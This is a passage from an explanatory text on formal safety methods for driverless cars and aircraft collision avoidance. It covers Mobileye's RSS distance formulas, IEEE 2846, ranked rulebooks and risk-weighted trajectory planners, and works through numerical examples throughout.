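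The drone version, ACAS Xu, has a table of more than 2 GB, and *Reluplex* (2017) describes an experimental attempt to replace it with 45 small neural networks. These networks give the highest score to the least suitable action, so "clear of conflict" should never score highest when an intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and that in one of them at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs produce the error. Such an error is more likely to cause a needless manoeuvre than a collision.

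A single bad score also does not show how a whole encounter would turn out. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore combines the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. It verifies that two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X are safe, as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes.

### What carries over to roads

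TCAS can issue a resolution advisory only against an aircraft that reports its altitude. Pedestrians carry no transponder, and a driverless car cannot tell them which way to go. Cars from different companies also have no shared channel for agreeing on complementary manoeuvres. A company could connect its own cars, but that network would not include cyclists or human drivers.

Pilots also have more time. According to ICAO training material, advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, while a car may have about one second. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in the five seconds a pilot has to begin responding. Airliners at cruising height usually have free space above and below them, whereas a car may have an oncoming lane on one side and a crowded pavement on the other. Five variables can describe an encounter between two aircraft, but describing a street with several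 pedestrians, parked vans and a cyclist takes many more, which makes the optimisation and the proof harder.

Road users without a shared communication channel have to coordinate through conventions that everyone knows beforehand, and braking in lane could be one. A convention works only if people can recognise when it applies. The right-of-way rules for aircraft were in force at Überlingen, but the BFU concluded that they had no practical significance because neither crew could judge the other's path in time. A pedestrian in daylight can see a braking car far more clearly than the crews could see each other, but has not been trained to respond to it.

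The design of ACAS X is easier to transfer to cars. A car could use a complicated calculation to choose among a few published emergency manoeuvres, which firefighters could learn without understanding the calculation. The car could not then use a better manoeuvre that was not on the list. Its designers would also need to decide in advance whose instruction prevails when the software, remote staff and a police officer disagree. The software need not prevail as it does with TCAS, because an officer at a junction may know something that the car's sensors cannot detect.

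## Mobileye's formal safety rules

The proofs for ACAS X let engineers check an advisory without analysing the calculation that produced it. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed something similar for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a group of formulas for how close a car may come to other road users and what it must do once it is too close. Any planner, including a learned one, can choose the car's path as long as the path satisfies the formulas.

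Mobileye's researchers wanted formulas because they thought test driving could never show that a car is safe enough. They put the rate of fatal crashes with human drivers at about one per million hours of driving, and argued that the public would expect machines to do a thousand times better, which means one per billion hours, or one per 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance, and on this argument a company would have to start counting again whenever it changed its planning software. Simulation has a related weakness, because a simulator that reproduces how people react to the current planner may still be wrong about how they would react to a new one that does something they find confusing.

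### Safe distance, danger and proper response

RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when someone is already in the way. A driver should also take care where the view is blocked, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the rules as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty that D'Amato and colleagues also started from.

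The formal version first defines safe distances. A car is a safe distance behind another if it could stop in time after the front car suddenly braked hard. Two cars are a safe sideways distance apart if both could briefly veer towards each other, correct themselves, and still have a small gap between them. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe at once. For example, cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways, but they are not in danger until one drifts towards the other.

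Once a situation becomes dangerous, each driver must make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. If the cars drifted together, they must stop moving sideways towards each other. If the rear car came too close, it must, after a short response time, brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than a set maximum.

The proof that this works moves forward through time, starting with the cars at a safe distance. The formulas define that distance so that, whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the rear car before it hits anything. The next dangerous moment therefore also follows a safe one, and the same argument applies. A car surrounded by others calculates its response to each of them and obeys the strictest limit.

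Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone complies, a state they call "utopia". *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that such proofs need constraints on all traffic participants as well as on the car itself. A narrower claim, which needs less cooperation, is that a car that always responds properly will never run into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than the set maximum.

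### The following-distance formula

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is:

$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration during that time is a, the minimum deceleration it will then apply is b_min, and the front car's maximum deceleration is b_max. If d is negative, the safe gap is zero. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, assuming, pessimistically, that it was speeding up when the front car braked. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

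Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.4 and 57.8 m, and subtracting the fourth, 25 m, gives a minimum gap of about 43 m. Raising b_min to 6 m/s² cuts the third term to 38.5 m and the gap to about 24 m.

| Values used | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 43 m | 2.2 |
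| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m | 1.2 |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 | 63 m | 3.1 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m | 2.4 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m | 3.4 |

The rows differ only in their assumptions, since the road and the cars' speeds are the same in each. Engineers or regulators have to choose those assumptions, and when they choose between 4 and 6 m/s² they decide how much risk to accept in return for more traffic. If every car is 4.5 m long, a lane with 43 m gaps carries about 1,500 cars an hour, and one with 24 m gaps carries about 2,500. The German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, gives 36 m at this speed, between the first two rows.

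RSS is a fixed rule, but setting its parameters takes a good deal of judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". In Kaplow's terms, the parameters turn the standard of reasonable care into a rule.

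The distance a car must keep from a pedestrian depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian will move. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could then move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a 50 cm circle around them. These assumptions are reasonable for an adult who has noticed the car, but a small child running after a ball may not stop at all.

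When something blocks its view, the car may assume a top speed for anyone hidden there. Under RSS, whether 17 mph was too fast for the Waymo in Santa Monica would depend largely on whether regulators had told cars to assume that people coming out from between queuing vehicles would be walking or running.

The braking limit can also increase the danger to someone in front of the car. Davnall's rule could mean braking at 9 m/s² or more on a good dry road. If regulators set b_max at 8 m/s², a car braking that hard for a child would breach its duty to the driver behind. Keeping to the limit would add about 1.3 m to its stopping distance from 50 km/h.

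### When another driver breaks the rules

A car that has complied with RSS may still be heading for a collision if another driver fails to respond properly. RSS then requires an evasive manoeuvre if a permissible one exists. The manoeuvre must avoid the collision and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. It must also respect the car's duties to everyone else nearby and stay within set limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* gives the example of a car behind a truck that drops boxes. The car should change lanes if it can do so without causing a new crash.

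RSS would therefore let the car move into an empty neighbouring lane, which Gerdes would also allow but Davnall would not. Its requirement not to cause another crash resembles the strict condition that D'Amato and colleagues adopted. Both ignore how serious each crash would be, so a car may not scrape a parked van to avoid a head-on collision.

The rule also leaves several choices open. When a car drifts in from the right, braking and moving left may both be permissible, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept either, so a driver behind who knew RSS thoroughly could not predict which would happen. If every manoeuvre would hit somebody, RSS requires the car to follow its basic duties and does not rank the victims.

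The car tests a manoeuvre by predicting that the other driver will carry on as before, for example by braking at the same rate until stationary. But people in danger often do something else, and if the other driver swerves into the same empty space, the two cars may collide there. The aircraft at Überlingen collided in a similar way, after both crews descended.

### Checking the formula

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined the RSS following-distance formula. It was part of a joint project meant to validate RSS from outside, but the project was only partly independent because Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye.

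Koopman and colleagues found collisions that the formula misses. It compares where the two cars come to rest, but they might touch before that. Suppose engineers know that the vehicle ahead is a heavily laden lorry and so lower b_max to 4 m/s², while their own car brakes at 8 m/s². With both vehicles at 20 m/s and the other values as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the car needs about 2.4 m because it is still moving faster than the lorry when it starts to brake. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. They added a second formula to cover it.

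A harder problem is that nobody knows the true values. Stronger brakes or better tyres may let the front car brake harder than b_max. The rear car's braking gets worse with wet or overheated brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up some of the grip. If the rear car keeps the 24 m gap from the table but can brake at only 4 m/s², it can hit the stationary car ahead at about 45 km/h.

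*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a paper by other researchers, proves that the RSS safety conditions are optimal and converts the verified rules into Python code for testing. This work supports the mathematics, but it cannot show that real drivers and brakes behave as RSS assumes.

*Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to brake early for human drivers, and estimates that this would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate is based on reasoning about what existing sensors can detect, not on crash records, so it is better read as a target.

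### Caution in dense traffic

A car could avoid most of these errors by assuming the worst, but it would then need very long following distances. If a single value of b_min, say 1 m/s², had to cover ice as well, a car travelling at 20 m/s would have to stay more than 200 m behind the next one, even on a dry day. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and each time the car would have to slow down to open it again.

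Mobileye makes the same point about a residential road with parked cars on both sides, where the safest car would drive "very, very slowly" and block the street. For instance, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² could go no faster than about 19 km/h if it had to stop for anyone appearing 5 m ahead. Mobileye argues that society already accepts some risk when it sets speed limits, and that regulators should decide how to balance safety against speed for driverless cars in each place they operate.

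Koopman and colleagues prefer to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat and dry or steep and icy, each with its own parameters. The car can then follow closely on a dry road and leave a larger gap on ice, and the proof still holds within each region. But the car has to recognise which region it is in. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it will use the wet-road parameters and leave too small a gap.

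### Errors in perception

The inequality is only as accurate as the distances and speeds put into it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye employees among its authors, states that RSS can ensure safe operation "if the perception is error-free". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two dangerous errors: a miss, in which the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a "ghost", in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous and may brake hard in front of someone.

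Mobileye's remedy is to have three separate subsystems, using different technologies, vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes either kind of error with probability p, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp², where c measures how far the subsystems tend to fail together and equals 1 if their errors are independent. With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c at 1, this limit is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets Mobileye's target. Engineers can test each subsystem on about 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

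If the subsystems often fail together, so that c is 100, the result is sixty times worse than the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. That is plausible for fog, but engineers would have to measure c for every other condition, including those they have not thought of.

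Mobileye now describes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar. A car that brakes when either one reports danger will miss an object only if both do, but it will also brake for false alarms from either.

### Blame and safety

RSS guarantees that a compliant car will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, so it may "drive at a normal speed, without worrying about the pedestrian". Many human drivers would slow down a little if the pedestrian were a child looking the other way.

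Mobileye counts perception failures separately from failures of what it calls driving policy. Its goal for driving policy is "zero events", meaning no accidents caused by the car's decisions. A fleet could meet that goal and still hit people who stepped out against the lights.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can rule out every crash, because on a busy motorway other cars can box it in and drive into it. The most anyone can ask is that it never causes a crash and that it compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, which is the purpose of the evasive rule. They also intend the formulas as a minimum, and the planner should normally drive more gently than the formulas require.

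However, the evasive rule helps only after a situation has become dangerous, and by then the car may be going too fast to avoid the pedestrian. Slowing down earlier for an inattentive child depends on the planner, whose choices the proof does not cover.

### From RSS to IEEE 2846

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, began work on a standard for decision-making in driverless cars. Weast led the working group, which used Mobileye's RSS model as its starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*.

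IEEE 2846, the standard that IEEE published in April 2022, is much more modest than RSS. For a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must take into account, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers still have to refine these assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows one way to do so, by deriving numerical limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic.

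IEEE 2846 does not specify how a car should behave. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard includes no procedure for assessing conformity and no guarantee that conforming cars will be safe with one another. One company might assume that other cars never brake harder than 6 m/s², while another company's cars brake at 8 m/s². The first company's cars could then run into the second's, even though both companies had considered the assumptions listed in the standard.

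The standard also covers only one side of predictability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standard specifies what other road users may reasonably do, but not what they may reasonably expect from the driverless car. A regulator may be able to use it to understand what a developer had in mind, but a cyclist can't use it to predict what the car will do next.

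IEEE's working-group page lists a 2024 guide to choosing and validating the values, and a 2025 amendment. The amendment does not cover perception and prediction errors, and IEEE does not claim that either document guarantees the safety of a whole system.

### RSS in Mobileye's cars

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to build RSS into a car. The main planner drives until the car breaks an RSS condition. A simpler controller then takes over, carries out the proper response, and hands back control once the condition holds again with some margin. This controller does a similar job to the path-checking layer in Waymo's cars, but engineers can write out all its rules.

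Mobileye still presents RSS as the basis of its driving policy, and Highways News' *Mobileye kicks off AV pilot in Germany* describes it as part of Mobileye Drive, the company's self-driving system. Mobileye (2026) reported in September that Mobileye Drive accounted for more than 60% of Germany's valid Level 4 testing permits. The company also plans its own robotaxi service in an American city, with about 100 cars in 2027, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

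These figures measure how widely companies are testing the system, not how safely it drives. TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, spent a year reviewing how Mobileye manages safety and gave a favourable recommendation in March 2026. Mobileye (2026) describes the review as covering processes, policies and the organisation of responsibilities, so it provides little evidence about whether the RSS parameters are well chosen.

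Mobileye is also adding a layer of judgement above the rules. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that this layer will reason slowly about context while a faster one makes the safety-critical decisions.

### What an auditor can check

After a crash, an auditor with the positions, speeds and parameters can calculate the safe distances for every moment before the impact. The auditor can then see when the situation became dangerous, which distance was too short, and whether each driver braked or stopped drifting as required. RSS assigns responsibility to any driver who did not. An auditor could learn far less from the weights of a learned planner. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) applies RSS in simulation, labelling each action as proper or improper at every time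 step.

The verdict depends on the parameters, though. Suppose the logs record two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, just before the front one brakes. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car was already too close and should have been braking, but if b_min is 6 m/s², it had done nothing wrong. An auditor can confirm which value the software used, but needs other evidence to judge whether that value was reasonable.

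Perception errors are harder to find this way. If the car never detected a pedestrian, its log contains no distance to that pedestrian and no violated inequality. The auditor has to check the raw sensor recordings or a witness's video. Even then, the auditor cannot use the formulas to work out why the software missed the person or why the planner set that speed.

RSS assigns no responsibility for some crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is following another at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the following car, with no room to swerve, hits that vehicle. Its software was entitled to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. That driver broke the rules but did not hit anything, and the researchers concede that it is unclear whether someone who was not in the collision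 can be held responsible under RSS.

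## Ranking rules or weighing risks on a blocked street

Mobileye's formulas limit how close a car may come to other road users, but they usually leave the planner several permitted paths to choose from. Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a narrow street and blocks the lane. The centre line beside it is solid, so the car would break a traffic rule by driving around the van, whose driver will be away for about two minutes. These are illustrative estimates for the car's two options:

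| | Waiting | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | none | 2 in a million |
| Solid lines crossed | 0 | 1 |
| Delay | 120 s | 5 s |

A planner can rank these three concerns and use a lower one only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. It can also combine all three into a single penalty score and take the path with the lower score.

### A priority order for rules

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, ranked their rules in what they call a rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a score for how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A speeding rule could count the seconds a car spends above 45 km/h, and a rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because the scores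 are graded and no outcome counts as impossible, the planner can still choose the least bad path when every path violates a rule.

The engineers then rank the rules by priority. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose the collision rule ranks above the line rule, and the line rule above the delay rule. Waiting behind the van violates the delay rule more than passing does, but it violates the collision rule less, so waiting is better. Nothing outranks the collision rule, so no amount of time saved can make up for the extra risk of passing.

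When two rules share a rank, engineers may merge them into one by adding their scores with chosen weights. If line crossing and delay shared a rank, for example, engineers could set a penalty of 20 for each line crossed and 1 for each second of delay, giving totals of 120 for waiting and 25 for passing. These totals would matter only if collision risk had not already settled the choice. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case the rulebook may not determine which of two paths is better.

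Censi and colleagues use such a gap in their own example of a blocked lane. The car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary. A rule against staying blocked ranks above the rules on lane keeping and on clearance from the obstacle, so either way of passing is better than stopping. But the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the engineers tried both orders. The car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the obstacle than the clearance rule allows. Unlike the car behind the van, which waits, this car passes its obstacle because none of these rules measures collision risk.

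The planner needs a complete ranking of the rules before it can drive. Censi and colleagues allow developers to rank two unranked rules, merge tied ones, or add a new rule with the lowest priority. They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each manufacturer fill in the rest.

The order may also determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, the engineers gave the planner false data in which two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When the engineers made it more important to avoid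 collisions that would be the car's fault than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking captures the idea behind RSS, but it also means accepting a faster impact to avoid blame.

The rulebook in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They thought only the top priority, human safety, was beyond discussion. They wanted public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

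### Risk as probability times harm

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, instead describes a planner that gives paths numerical penalties. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user nearby. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, calculates a penalty for each path in the best level available, and follows the one with the lowest penalty. It repeats the process at the next time step.

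Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a spread around the most likely path, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability of a collision. Harm runs from 0, for no injury, to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate it with a statistical model that they fitted to American crash records, using separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately leave out age and gender. The main input is how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

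$$\Delta v = \frac{M}{m + M}\,u \qquad\qquad u = \sqrt{v^2 + V^2 - 2vV\cos\alpha}$$

Here m is the person's mass, including any vehicle, and v is their speed. M and V are the same quantities for the other party, α is the angle between their directions, and u is the speed at which they meet. If a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist. A collision with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a harm of 0.2 would give the risk of 2 in a million shown in the table.

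The planner combines these risks in a formula with four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk across all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call minimising it the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so a high value means some people bear much more risk than others. J_M gives priority to the worst-off person by using the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This harm is raised to a power, which engineers can increase to reduce its influence. J_R accounts for responsibility by subtracting part of the risk to people who helped create it, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road against the rules. It never subtracts all of that person's risk, because the planner would then ignore them.

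A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. A path above this limit is invalid, and the planner may use it only if no valid path remains. The planner weighs comfort and progress as well as risk when it has valid paths, but considers only risk when it has none.

These principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 2 in a million and the van driver to none, while another exposes each of them to 2.1 in a million. If the other terms are the same for both paths, weighting average risk and equality equally gives totals of 3 and 2.1 in a million. The planner chooses the second path because its total is lower, even though it is riskier for both people.

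Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence, because the worst-harm term leaves out probability. A possible harm of 0.3 is 150,000 times larger than a risk of 2 in a million, and would far outweigh it unless engineers raised the harm value to a high enough power to shrink it.

### The Munich simulations and a later challenge

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for comparing planners. Some came from recordings of real traffic, while others were artificial and designed to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers compared their ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

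Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Taking risk into account reduced it for everyone. The car itself faced similar risk under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less under the ethical one. The simulated crashes largely confirmed this pattern, except that total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to unavoidable errors in estimating risk.

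The other road users in these simulations followed set paths and did not react to the car. The researchers therefore left out the responsibility principle, and the results cannot show how people would respond to a car that drives this way.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may calculate with certainty that there is enough room, but the other driver has had no warning. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do next.

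They ran 683 scenarios with the planner minimising risk from the car's point of view, from everyone else's, or from an average of the two. Using the average reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%, compared with using only the car's point of view. Using only other people's points of view gave the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk.

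In one merging scene, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not. The planner thus accounts for predictability, but the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict a driverless car are still at an early stage. Their percentages also measure the planner's own cost function, not crashes.

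### A trace of risk, or a hidden number

A car that ranks its rules strictly would still wait if the risk of passing were 2 in a trillion, or if the van stayed all day. Crossing the line and being delayed can affect its choice only when two paths have exactly the same collision risk, which almost never happens with real estimates.

Small errors in those estimates can therefore decide what the car does. Waiting also carries some risk, since an impatient driver may try to overtake both the car and the van. If the software put that risk at 2.1 in a million, the same ranking would send the car across the solid line to reduce the risk by 0.1 in a million, a smaller difference than any planner can estimate on a street.

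A weighted planner avoids this problem because a small risk adds only a small cost. The Munich formula has no separate charge for crossing a line, so this calculation adds one. With weights of 10 million on risk, 20 on the line and 1 on each second of delay, the costs are:

$$\text{waiting} = 120 \qquad\qquad \text{passing} = 10^7 \times \frac{2}{10^6} + 20 + 5 = 45$$

The car passes. If engineers raise the weight on risk to 100 million, the penalty for passing rises to 225 and the car waits. The decision changes at a weight of 47.5 million, but nobody on the street can tell whether the car's weight is above or below that. A software update could raise it from 40 million to 50 million, and other drivers would notice only when the car stopped behind a van that it would have passed the day before.

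These weights determine how much time the car must save before it accepts a given extra risk. At a weight of 10 million, it will accept an extra risk of one in a million to save more than 10 seconds, and at 100 million it must save more than 100 seconds. A fleet that passed a million such vans would save about 32,000 hours and would probably have about ten collisions, with an average harm of 0.2 each. People may disagree about whether the time saved justifies the collisions, but with a weighted planner an engineer decides this by choosing the weight.

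### Thresholds, exceptions and published weights

One way to repair a strict ranking is to ignore risks below a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and a limit, and scores a path only by how far it exceeds the limit:

$$\text{excess} = \max(\text{risk} - \text{threshold},\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 5 in a million, waiting and passing count as equal on collision risk. The car still does not move, because the next rule in the order forbids crossing the line. Engineers would also have to rank avoiding a long blockage above the line rule, as Censi and colleagues did in their example, or allow a limited violation of the line rule.

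Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The car can hold its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop or move a metre sideways. If it slows gently, some pedestrians would take this as an invitation to cross, so the probability that someone steps out rises from 0.1% to 1%. A violation is measured by the square of the impact speed. The expected violation is 1.75 for slowing gently, nearly eight times the 0.225 for holding speed. Braking to a stop or moving sideways avoids a collision.

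Even with the rules in the same order, the car's choice depends on how engineers measure and limit risk. If they accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car holds its speed, since that violates none of the other rules. If they accept only a smaller chance, it stops or moves over, depending on how far the lane rule lets it drift. If they consider only the worst case, and tolerate an impact at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, it slows gently. If a regulator published the order of the rules without the thresholds, people could not predict what the car would do.

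Thresholds also treat nearly equal risks differently. A path with a risk of 4.9 in a million passes the test and one with 5.1 fails, though the estimates are probably too rough to tell them apart. Below the threshold, the rule doesn't favour safer paths, so the car might choose a risk of 4.9 in a million over 0.1 to save a single second. Wongpiromsarn intends this, because it gives the lower-ranked rules some influence. The Munich planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, but its weights still count risk below that limit.

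A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), turns the method into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with the highest-ranked rule and keeps every option whose risk is below that rule's threshold or, if there are none, the options that exceed it least. It then applies the next rule to the options that remain. Finding an exact answer usually takes too much computing, so the algorithm approximates one and reports a limit on how far its choice could be from the best available option under each rule. That limit is guaranteed only if engineers know how quickly the risk can change between similar options. This is hard to know beside a parked van, where moving slightly to one side may bring a hidden pedestrian into the car's path.

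Engineers could also write an exception into the rules, such as letting a car cross a solid line at walking pace if it has waited 30 seconds behind a stationary vehicle and can see 60 m of empty road. Other drivers could learn that rule far more easily than a set of weights. Without an exception, the car can get stuck. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental planner that looks up the local traffic rules and removes any manoeuvre that would break them, so it disables overtaking wherever it detects a no-passing zone.

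Exceptions can also change the order of priorities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, includes rulebooks in which an ambulance on duty may put progress above the road rules and drive against the traffic. But the car has to recognise when an exception applies. The exception for parked vans would be dangerous if the software mistook a van queuing at a junction for a parked one and pulled out to overtake the queue.

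The obvious way to make a weighted planner more predictable is to publish its weights. Geisslinger and colleagues released their code but did not settle the weights or the maximum acceptable risk, which they want society to agree on. They also suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different values. If individuals could choose, two identical cars might arrive behind the same van and act differently, and other drivers could not tell which settings each car had.

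Publication would help investigators more than people on the street. An auditor with the weights and the logged estimates could repeat the calculation and see that the car passed because 45 is less than 120. With a rulebook, the auditor could identify the rule that determined what the car did. As with RSS, neither check would reveal an oncoming cyclist that the car had failed to detect.

### Breaking a traffic rule for safety

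The van also raises the question of whether a driverless car should ever break a traffic rule on purpose. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that it should be able to do so to reduce danger. They consider cars that exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. In their approach, the car breaks a rule only if doing so carries a lower overall risk of harm than obeying it.

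By that test, the car in the table has to wait, because passing saves time but adds risk. It could pass if waiting were more dangerous than passing, for instance if drivers behind kept pulling out into oncoming traffic to get around it. The test is stricter than the weighted planner that passed at a cost of 45, which could cross the line to save time.

Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every exception in advance, since roads, weather and traffic vary too much. They also doubt that a car could learn the right behaviour from examples alone. Crashes are too rare to provide enough examples, and a system that has only copied behaviour has no principles to apply in a new situation and cannot justify what it did. They propose that governments, with advice from citizens and industry, define "ethical goal functions" for the software to optimise when the traffic rules are not enough.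 These functions could differ between regions and change over time, and manufacturers could still design cars with different driving styles.

A car that breaks rules for good reasons may still surprise people. Reed and colleagues note that if other road users expect driverless cars always to stop at a red light, driving through one could amount to the offence of driving without reasonable consideration. They cite a 2021 study by Goodall, who found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind and suspected that the way the automated vehicles stopped at junctions had contributed. The finding suggests that following drivers misjudge these cars, though it seems to concern ordinary stops more than emergency braking.

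Enforcement is another difficulty. Police rarely see a human driver briefly exceed the speed limit, and they often let minor offences go, but an automated car records its own speed continuously. Authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute every small breach in the logs, including those made to avoid something worse.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry, about a situation much like the blocked street. The experts watched a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. The researchers asked what everyone would do next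 and why.

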